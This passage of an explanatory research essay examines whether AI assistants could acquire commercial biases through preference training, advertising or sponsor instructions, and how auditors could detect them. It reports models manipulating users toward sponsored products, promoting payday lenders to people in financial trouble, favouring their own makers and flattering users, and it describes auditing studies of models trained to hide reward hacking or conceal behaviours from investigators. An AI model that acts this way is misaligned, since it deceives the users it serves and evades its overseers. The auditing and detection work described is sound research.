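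The method depends on the model writing two distinct kinds of answer, so it suits a model that has not yet gone through preference training. Once a model mentions a brand in every answer, the answers form only one cluster, and an auditor looking for a hidden aim would need other methods.

### What carries over to a commercial assistant?

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters and came from older generations than today's leading assistants. PoisonBench found that the effect of model size varied between model families, so its results give no basis for predicting whether larger models would be easier or harder to bias.

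A bigger uncertainty is whether brand mentions and answer quality are correlated in ordinary models. Hahm and colleagues created this link deliberately and leave open whether it arises by itself. It plausibly could, because a model trained on more text about one manufacturer than about the others will tend to feature that manufacturer in its most detailed answers. Hahm and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that reward models trained on truthfulness data can show a political bias, which suggests that such links exist outside experiments designed to create them. A developer could check for brands directly by having raters score an untrained assistant's answers to shopping questions, then comparing the scores of answers that name each brand.

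If that check found a link, it wouldn't necessarily mean that users were being harmed, because sometimes mentioning the brand is what makes an answer good. The harm begins when training makes the model mention the brand in answers where it adds nothing, as happened with "AI".

The source of the labels is another limitation. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons used to train the models in *Alignment Tampering*. The crowd workers also favoured similar answers, but nobody trained a model on their choices. Baumgärtner's and Fu's teams started with datasets based on human judgments, but the teams themselves chose which of the altered answers should win.

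All three studies also measured brand promotion by counting brand names, with some checks on tone. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that harm would require the mentions to persuade someone, which they did not test. For example, mentioning Coca-Cola in an answer about wrinkles might not lead anyone to buy it.

The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because they used general prompts, and the brands hardly ever appeared in answers to these before the researchers intervened. When Fu and colleagues trained models on clean data, Tesla appeared in no more than 10 of 8,552 answers. Brands are much more common when someone asks which laptop to buy, so preference training has more to amplify, and a recommendation would look natural. Increasing how often a brand appears in such answers from 10% to 25% could be worth more to its manufacturer than a slogan in every reply, and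 would be much harder to notice.

Researchers could test this more directly by training one model on labels from paid raters who are instructed to favor answers that name specific products, and another on labels from raters without that instruction, both with a realistic KL penalty. They could then compare how often the two models recommend particular brands to people who ask what to buy.

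## Do companies steer answers commercially, and would they use raters to do it?

AI companies already earn money from conversations about what to buy. OpenAI has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026, and promises that they don't affect the answers. A company that wanted its model's answers to increase sales could give the model hidden instructions, auction influence over the text, or train the model on preferences skewed toward sales. Only the last method would involve raters, so whether to expect it depends on its advantages over the other two.

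### Advertising in ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to object to steering answers commercially. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, he had warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people which product to buy or where to go on holiday.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its launch announcement, *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the ads go to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. The ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI chooses them by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have reacted to, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

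The test soon became a large business. OpenAI extended it to eight more countries in the spring, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil, and announced 31 European markets in August. By 21 October it had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, but adding the 26 new countries to its September figure of 63 makes 89. The same article reports 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October. The October figure includes everyone who has run a campaign since February, so growth may have been slower than these figures suggest.

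OpenAI's income from these ads increasingly depends on what users do. In May it let advertisers pay per click instead of per view. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by the end of August most campaigns were either billed per click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase, and ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI has since added. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that the brand sponsors, and the brand decides what information the agent draws on, such as its product list or help pages. If a laptop maker's agent can draw only on that maker's catalogue, it has little basis for recommending a rival's machine or a cheap memory module, even if its training was neutral. The user chooses to enter the sponsored conversation, but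 it takes place inside the product that was giving them independent advice a moment earlier.

Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' own descriptions for *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), and the table shows them as of May 2026.

| Product | Advertising and shopping |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer for free and Go users |
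| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above and below the overview, and within it in some markets |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; chats may personalise ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms; no disclosed paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards and checkout; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
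| Claude | No ads |

Besides leaving out ad slots, Anthropic states that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses and that Claude will not include product placements nobody asked for. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that auctions places inside the generated text.

### What "answer independence" covers

When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT, it wrote that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It calls this principle answer independence and lists it among the things that "will always remain true".

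OpenAI's other limits are less firm. In February it said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics, and that it would expand as its safeguards matured. By the autumn, it was training models to distinguish someone discussing their own mental illness, where it rules ads out, from someone learning about mental illness in general, where an ad may be acceptable. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports this distinction from interviews with OpenAI's advertising engineers.

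The engineers also described how the system chooses ads. A language model they call the orchestrator summarises the conversation, works out what the user is trying to do, and writes search queries to find suitable ads. If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might search for hiking shoes, though the user never connected the two questions. The system then filters and scores the ads, and an auction among the best picks the winner and sets the price. OpenAI trains the orchestrator to consider the value to the user before the value to the advertiser, and regards showing no ad as a normal result. The orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answer.

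Outsiders can confirm part of this. *How ChatGPT serves ads* recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to the phones of consenting participants. The ads arrived in the same stream as the answer's text, but as separate, structured objects, each with its own advertiser identifier and tracking codes. A conversation about visiting the Great Wall brought a Grubhub ad titled "Get Chinese Food Delivered". This fits OpenAI's description of a separate system that matches ads to topics, though the match here was poor. The recordings can't show what shaped the answer before it reached the phone.

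Advertisers can't check the answers around their ads for favouritism either. They receive totals such as views, clicks and conversions, and OpenAI does not plan to show them the prompts behind their ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Withholding the prompts protects users' privacy. Academic work has begun with a different question. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads.

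A researcher could ask ChatGPT the same questions on a free account and on a paid plan without ads. A consistent difference in the answers might reveal an instruction that OpenAI gives only where it shows ads. But if both plans use the same model, the comparison would not reveal a commercial bias from training, because it would affect both equally. To find the source of such a bias, the researcher would need OpenAI's instructions to raters, its preference data and the measures it uses to choose between candidate models.

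It is also unclear whether the promise covers self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products without being paid to. Qiu and Mei distinguish this from paid advertising. A model that nudged people towards OpenAI's subscriptions would not be letting an ad influence its answers. OpenAI's statement that it optimises for helpfulness would seem to rule out such nudging, but in training, "helpful" means whatever raters, users and AI judges reward.

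### Models that follow a sponsor's instructions

Researchers have tested how readily models favour a sponsor when instructed to. The instructions were mostly in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before a conversation and that users normally don't see. Nobody trained the models to prefer the sponsors' products.

Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a flight website. According to the system prompt, the site had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

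*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and two OpenAI models that Wu's team had also tested. The open models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81% across models. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, while Wu and colleagues' results imply a rate of about 71%. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies.

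Some of the replies were hard to justify as help for the user. In a second test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline, and GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative 79% of the time. In a third, the system prompt contained instructions to promote three payday lenders, and the user described financial trouble. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 100 of their trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

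The figures for payday lenders need some caution. A program counted any reply that named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, so a warning against such loans would count too. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put this error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Their first attempt also mismeasured sponsored flight recommendations. The rate appeared to be 4.7% because the AI judge used up its space on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict.

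The replication also found a simple defence, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. This request, about thirty tokens long, cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's models. The sponsored flight is presumably hard to justify when both prices are side by side. A table helps less when all the options are bad, as with payday loans. No one has shown that the defence would work against a preference learned in training, which could affect what the model puts in the table.

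*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people act on a model's recommendations, using 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each chose a book to receive from a large catalogue of real titles, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a person who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

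| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

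The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant scores the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the model openly tried to persuade people, only 22% noticed any bias, but those who did could usually say which books it had promoted.

Replacing search with chat made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade raised the rate by about 34 percentage points over chat with neutral descriptions, and even the concealed version raised it by about 14. Labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they may help a little or not at all.

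The stakes were low. After choosing, participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and roughly two thirds did. People who care so little about their choice are probably easier to steer than someone spending $1,000 on a laptop. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, because the researchers picked them at random. When participants in the persuasion groups learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. Most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it, so the experiment is strong evidence that the system influenced choices but weaker evidence that it harmed people.

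These results show that leading models can sell and that buyers seldom notice, which makes commercial steering worth worrying about. But a few lines of instruction produced the effect without any change to the preference data, which suggests that a company wouldn't need raters to steer answers this way.

### Selling influence over the text

An operator could also let advertisers bid for influence over what the model writes. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier proposals by whether advertisers bid repeatedly for the next token or passage as the model writes, or bid on whole responses.

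Soumalias and colleagues (2024) proposed a design of the second kind, and its objective has the same form as that of RLHF:

maximise E[ Σᵢ vᵢ(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here vᵢ(x, y) is the value that advertiser i reports for having the model give answer y to prompt x, and the sum runs over all the advertisers. The rest is as before, so the solution also looks familiar:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σᵢ vᵢ(x, y) / β )

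Bids replace the raters' reward. The user's interests enter only through π_ref, the ordinary model. This assumes that this model writes useful answers and that staying close to it preserves their quality.

Without retraining the model, the system can draw several answers from it, collect the advertisers' values for each, and pick an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(Σᵢ vᵢ / β). Suppose it draws four answers about the slow laptop. Three suggest more memory and one recommends a certain brand of laptop. Without bids, each has a 25% chance. If the laptop maker reports a value of 1 for its answer and β is 0.5, that answer's weight rises from 1 to e², or about 7.4, and its chance rises to 71%. If a memory seller then reports a value of 0.5 for each of the other three, their weights rise to about 2.7 each and the laptop maker's chance falls to 48%. The design sets payments so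 that advertisers do best by reporting their true values.

This has an effect close to what biased preference labels would have, but it happens when the model answers rather than during training. The operator can change the bids for the next user, charge for the result and stop at any time.

In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose selling influence inside the model instead. They identify units in the network that respond strongly to one brand and weakly to its competitors, then multiply the activity of the top k units while the model writes. A larger k makes the brand more prominent. Each advertiser chooses from a menu of k values and prices. The platform sets the menu to maximise its revenue plus a weighted score for the quality of the answer. The platform also chooses the weight on quality, which determines how much advertising the user sees.

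Xu and colleagues keep ads separate from the answer. Their model first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers bid on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines, and the system inserts their prewritten ads between passages, leaving the answer's sentences unchanged. The system can label every ad because each one's starting point is known. In the researchers' survey of 48 people, 65% called ads in chatbot responses unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The sample is small, but the result helps explain why companies have been cautious.

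### Why a company might use raters

A company that wanted to favour sponsors could hide this more easily in preference training than in a written instruction, which an employee could copy or a court could demand. A bias in the raters' labels ends up spread through the model's weights, and the rater guidelines behind it need not mention sales. The company already controls those guidelines, so it would need no new systems.

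Steering answers through raters could benefit OpenAI without favouring a particular advertiser. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation, so it has more chances to sell ads when conversations turn to buying things. Suppose 40% of conversations about slow laptops get as far as choosing a new one, and raters' preferences push this to 50%. A quarter more of these conversations would then suit a laptop ad, whichever manufacturer wins the auction. Qiu and Mei would call this content framing, which favours a whole category of product. They consider it harder to detect than a brand mention, because the user cannot see the answer that the model would otherwise have given.

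Companies have also already put business measures into training. Meta trained a model on clicks, and OpenAI added users' approval to ChatGPT's reward. Neither case involved telling paid raters to favour sales, but both show that companies will train on a commercially useful signal when they believe it also reflects quality.

OpenAI faces financial pressure to sell advertising. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports a revenue target of $2.5 billion for the advertising business, and AdExchanger reports a goal of $100 billion by 2030, a hundred times the rate that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI says that it puts users' trust first, their benefit second and advertisers third. But Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday for *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* that optimising for trust and optimising for advertisers are "often incompatible".

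All this establishes a motive and an opportunity. It doesn't establish that raters would be a sensible choice.

### Why other methods suit advertisers better

A company that sells promotion has to show its customers what they bought. Qiu and Mei define the commercial influence of an intervention π as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The effect of a commercial intervention on a user with preferences u in context c is the probability that the system recommends product x, or that the user selects it, with the intervention, minus the same probability without it. If the intervention is an ad slot or an instruction in the prompt, the company can estimate both probabilities by switching it off for some users. If the influence comes from training, estimating the probability without it requires another model, trained in the same way on neutral labels. The company would have to build that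 model just to calculate what to charge, so this influence is much harder to charge for than clicks on a labelled ad.

Advertisers also come and go too quickly for their preferences to be trained into a model. A campaign may last a week, but a preference in the weights stays until the developer replaces the model. Yun and colleagues dismiss RLHF and DPO for this reason, saying that these methods fix behaviour in the model and are impractical when several advertisers compete over each query. OpenAI's advertisers include many direct competitors, so training ChatGPT to prefer one laptop maker would give the others a reason to advertise elsewhere.

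These two objections are convincing against paid promotion of a brand, but much weaker against a general lean towards buying. No single advertiser pays for such a lean, and it would benefit the platform whichever ad campaigns were running.

Steering raters in secret is hard, because they have to know what to reward. Training documents from xAI and OpenAI have already leaked, so a guideline that told raters to favour advertisers would probably reach the press. A guideline that asked for concrete recommendations might leak too, but nobody would find it remarkable. The risk of leaks therefore protects against crude instructions to raters, but it may push a dishonest company to use an AI judge instead, which needs far fewer people.

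Exposure could also lose a company customers. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran commercials in which a trainer and a therapist interrupt their advice to sell something. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. The figures don't separate the effect of the commercials from that of other events in those weeks, but they suggest that a rival can win customers just by raising the idea of compromised advice. Proof that ChatGPT's answers were steered commercially would give users a stronger reason to switch.

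The commercial case for restraint is strong in 2026 but could weaken as OpenAI's advertising business grows. Advertising income of $1 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, comes to less than a dollar each. A Go subscription costs $8 a month, or $96 a year, so when one subscriber cancels in disgust, OpenAI loses about as much as ads bring in from a hundred average users. If advertising income reached $100 billion with the same number of users, it would come to nearly $100 each, and losing a subscriber would matter much less.

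The prospect of exposure also does not always deter companies. Digiday points to Facebook, which settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on up to 87 million people through a quiz app. A company can break a promise through inattention, without anyone weighing the consequences of being caught.

Open advertising may meet much of the demand anyway. OpenAI can add formats such as Sponsored Agents, charge more for them and point out that users chose to click. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, which could mean more sponsored chats or something closer to the answer itself. Either would bring in money more directly than persuading thousands of raters to prefer answers that recommend new laptops.

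### A plan or a drift

The leaked guidelines from xAI and OpenAI, OpenAI's descriptions of its advertising system, and Qiu and Mei's account of current products contain no case of a company steering a deployed model's raters towards its commercial interests. None of these sources is an audit of preference data, so they offer only limited reassurance. But the claim that a company has done this remains conjecture, and the objections above make a deliberate scheme to promote advertisers through raters unlikely.

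Answers could also tilt toward sales without anyone planning it. Product managers might notice that users give more thumbs up to answers with specific product suggestions, and that these answers lead to more purchases. They might ask for the rater guidelines to reward specific suggestions, and the guideline writers might agree because vague advice is a common complaint. Raters would then choose an answer that names two laptops over one that suggests clearing the disk. Everyone involved could sincerely believe they were making the product more helpful.

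A model's answers can also drift towards selling without any involvement from raters. Suppose a company has several candidate models of similar quality and releases the one that does best in a trial with users, with advertising revenue among the measures. If each release brings in 2% more per conversation than the last because its answers encourage buying slightly more, ten releases would raise revenue per conversation by about 22%, though no single release would look like a decision to put revenue ahead of users. OpenAI let patterns of use influence its choice of model in April 2025, when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

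The arguments against deliberate steering hardly apply to this process, which can happen without an advertiser to bill, a secret for contractors to leak or a manager willing to risk the company's reputation. It happens only if commercial measures influence either the labels or the choice of model, and there is no public evidence that advertising revenue has influenced either at OpenAI. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that the company doesn't use ads to keep people on the platform for longer and that it aims to create value for users.

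Drift is therefore the more plausible way for raters to end up serving a company's commercial interests, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. It is also harder to rule out with a promise about ads. The separation that OpenAI's engineers describe applies when ChatGPT writes an answer and the orchestrator looks for an ad. To prevent drift, OpenAI would also have to keep advertising results from the people who write rater guidelines and choose which model to release.

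## How could a trained commercial bias be detected?

A gradual drift towards selling would carry no "Sponsored" label, so finding it would require measurement. Anyone can collect a chatbot's answers, but only the company, or an auditor it lets in, can examine a closed model's weights, its reward model, or the preference data and rater guidelines behind it.

### What users notice

Users are bad at detecting commercial bias, even when it is advertising inserted on purpose. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One version had no ads, a second mentioned products matched to the user's interests in its answers, and a third did the same but added a "Sponsored" link. The researchers told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

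In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Even with the "Sponsored" link, 49% noticed no ads. The share who miss unlabelled ads is presumably at least as large. People who used the GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads rated it more credible and helpful than any other group rated theirs.

Tang and Shin (2026) describe the chatbots in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* as "trained" to embed ads, but they steered existing models with prompts. Their chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant.

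Most people in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment noticed no bias, even when the model's replies were designed to be highly persuasive. A bias from preference training could be much fainter. For example, it might raise one laptop brand's share of recommendations from 10% to 13%. The unbiased model could also have written any of the biased model's answers, and a user who asks only once has nothing to compare the answer with.

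### Swapping the brand names

An auditor who can see only the model's answers can run a paired test. The auditor gives the model a list of ten laptops with their prices, memory and battery life, and asks which one to buy. In one version, the third laptop has the suspected brand's name. In the other, the auditor swaps that name with the name of a rival's laptop elsewhere in the list. If names make no difference, the model will recommend the third laptop equally often in both versions. The auditor repeats this with many lists and shuffles the laptops within them, because position can also affect the choice.

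Suppose the true rates are 13% with the suspected brand's name and 10% with the rival's. The number of answers needed for each version is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 answers per version. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 25% would take only about 100 answers per version.

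An auditor who tests 50 brands at that threshold should expect two or three false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per brand raises the requirement to about 3,850 answers per version. The formula also assumes independent answers. An auditor learns less from twenty answers to one prompt than from one answer to each of twenty prompts, so the prompts should vary, and both versions should use the same set of lists.

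A test for commercial bias has to run on the product people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. For the same question, ChatGPT's website and its programming interface (API), which researchers often use instead, shared on average only 12% of the web domains they displayed as sources. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

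A model's product recommendations can vary while still favouring the same brands. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) examined the top five recommendations from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on a range of topics. On average, each model's most frequent brand or other entity appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers across different wordings of the question.

### What else a brand name can carry

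A model may favour a brand for reasons unrelated to anyone's commercial aims. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same rating, price and description, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. There is no evidence that the brands had paid OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for this. The models had probably seen the real names many times in pretraining and had never seen the invented ones.

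This preference was total but easy to overturn. Chu and Hou estimate that the invented brand needed a rating advantage of only about 0.075 stars to win half of its head-to-head comparisons. With the smallest rating advantage they tested, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. A paired test's result therefore depends heavily on how similar the auditor makes the products. Identical listings show the largest brand effect, and large differences in quality can hide it, so a fair audit needs to cover the range of differences that shoppers actually encounter.

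A maker's name can also be legitimate evidence of quality. If one maker's laptops break down less often and the listing doesn't mention reliability, a good adviser would lean towards that maker. The auditor can add reliability figures to the listing, but can't list everything a name implies.

Models from other companies offer a partial control for both problems. If the suspected brand gains three points from its name in one company's model and two and a half in everyone else's, only the extra half point needs a special explanation. To detect an excess of three points, the auditor needs about twice as many answers per version as for an original gap of the same size, because the comparison contains the random error of four rates instead of two. The comparison would also miss a bias that all the companies share, for instance because they hire the same data vendors.

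Swapping brand names in a prompt can't detect a general bias towards buying, because both versions already ask which laptop to buy. An auditor could test for this bias by describing slow laptops that a repair technician has examined, then counting how often the model recommends replacing the ones that are easy to repair.

### Do models favour their own makers?

A company's own products are a natural test case because the company has an obvious interest in them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behaviour, and used three AI models as judges. One category was brand bias, which means making the chatbot's own company or products look better. Another was user retention, which here means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, rather than whether the user came back.

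| Model | Brand bias | User retention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 93% |
| Average of all 14 | 29% | 77% |

Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a model's answers alone can't show that it was designed to do so. A model that ranked GPT-4 first in 2024 might have been right, and the test had no independent measure of which chatbot deserved the praise. The prompts were adversarial, so the rates don't describe ordinary conversations, and the researchers couldn't test the models with the private system prompts used in the companies' products. The judges weren't neutral either, since Gemini rated its own family's answers more leniently for brand bias than the other two judges did.

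*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) uses performance benchmarks as a baseline for models' rankings of AI companies. On average, models placed their own makers 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to one extra position in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which product is best, so a gap this small could partly reflect errors in the benchmarks.

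Programming advice shows why a test for commercial bias needs to compare models from different companies. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a speech-recognition program. It replaced the program's open-source service with a paid one from Google, which looks like self-dealing. But when the researchers asked seven models from different makers for new speech-recognition code, the models used Google's services in more than 78% of cases, and DeepSeek's model did so in 98.6%. DeepSeek has no apparent reason to sell Google's products, so examples in public code are a likelier cause, at least of the preference that all the models share. The full study analysed about 590,000 answers and cost a little over $5,000 in computing, so an outsider can afford tests of this size.

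Other results also weaken the suspicion that models simply favour the company that made them. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not rate their own company's code more favourably. *Value leakage*, a forum post, prompted a debate about whether Claude's estimates favoured Anthropic. One reader replied that Gemini showed most of the same shift, and that none of the models compared was clearly a neutral reference.

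The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write the name of one of two AI models after each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Gemini for 98% of the words. Through the API, the figure was 53%, no different from chance.

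Lehr and colleagues traced the difference to the system prompt, which identifies the model as ChatGPT on the website but not in the API. When they added this information, the preference returned. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini for more than 99% of the words. It also favoured OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words when told that it was ChatGPT, but for 10% when told that it was Gemini.

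A fixed attachment to OpenAI in the weights can't explain this reversal. Training seems to have produced a general tendency to speak well of whatever the model is told it is, so which company benefits depends on one line of text. The tendency carried over weakly to practical judgments. Models rated a hospital chatbot slightly safer when it was built on the system they had been told they were, often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

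### Searching the model itself

An auditor who has the weights can run the model without its usual system prompt, control the exact text it continues and inspect its internal activity. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that aim, then asked four teams of human investigators to find the aim without being told what it was. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

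That project introduced user persona sampling, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. Another of its methods drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. A model that has learned to hide something in its replies may reveal it in other kinds of writing.

Investigators can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0%, the best result, when a second AI model wrote varied openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only its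 text.

Self-promotion was among the easier behaviours to detect. It appeared in ordinary answers, so the agent reliably found it through conversation. It was harder to detect a behaviour that depended on the user. Some models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it made two of these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. The same method might reveal a model that favours a brand only with certain customers.

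The training method affected the success rate more than any tool did. For models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and were then trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation not to confess it, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely. None of the 14 planted behaviours involved promoting an outside company's brand, and a small commercial bias in the weights may not involve a secret that the model could reveal.

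For such a lean, weights are more useful if the auditor also has the model from before preference training. The formula for the optimal policy can be rearranged for two answers, y_A and y_B, that are identical except for the brand:

log[ π(y_A | x) / π_ref(y_A | x) ] − log[ π(y_B | x) / π_ref(y_B | x) ] = ( r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B) ) / β

Calculating the left side requires only the probabilities the two models give to the two texts. In the earlier brand example, with a bonus of 0.20 and β at 0.1, the result would be 2. Any preference the starting model already had cancels out, so pretraining text can't cause a false alarm. Real training reaches the optimum only approximately, but a consistent difference across hundreds of such pairs would still show that this stage had favoured the brand. The method also works on a model that names the brand in every answer, where Hahm and colleagues' clustering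 test would fail.

### Testing the reward model

An auditor with access to the reward model can score the matched pairs directly, without using the policy. They write an answer recommending a laptop, make a copy with another brand's name, score both and subtract one score from the other. If the average difference is again 0.20, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with the thousands of answers needed to find a three-point gap in recommendations.

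Giving the same pairs to the raters then distinguishes the two failures of preference training. If the raters also favour the brand, the reward model has learned a bias in their labels. If they have no preference, the reward model has introduced the bias itself, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon and vagueness.

But a reward model can pass this test and still promote a brand if the language model's better answers tend to name it, as happened with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. Matched pairs miss this because they hold quality constant, which removes the link between quality and naming the brand. The auditor also has to score the language model's natural answers and check whether those that name the brand get higher scores. If they do while the matched pairs show no preference, the higher scores probably come from the quality of those answers, not from the brand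 name itself.

### Where did the bias come from?

Qiu and Mei distinguish three commercial causes that can look alike in a model's answers. An advertiser may have paid, which calls for disclosure; the platform may have favoured its own products, which calls for competition law; or an outsider may have manipulated the material the model read, which calls for better security.

Outsiders may not need much skill to bias a model's recommendations. When Chu and Hou added claims of authority, such as invented clinical trials, to an unknown skincare brand's description, the models chose it over the real brand 73% of the time, up from about 4%. If a shopping partner supplied such descriptions, an auditor who saw only the recommendations might wrongly attribute the bias to the raters.

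Each possible source of a tilt leaves different evidence.

| Possible source | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The tilt disappears when the same weights run without the prompt |
| Web pages or a partner's product data | The tilt changes when the auditor removes or swaps that material |
| Pretraining text | The base model already has the tilt, and other companies' models often share it |
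| Demonstrations written by raters | The tilt appears during supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference labels | The tilt appears during preference training, and raters favour the brand in matched pairs |
| A link between the brand and better answers | Raters are neutral in matched pairs, but natural answers that name the brand score higher |
| Choice of model for release | Rejected candidates have less of the tilt than the released one |

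A commercial bias may come from several sources at once. Outsiders can run few of these checks on a closed product, and the company can run them only if it has kept the earlier versions of the model, its prompts and the product data.

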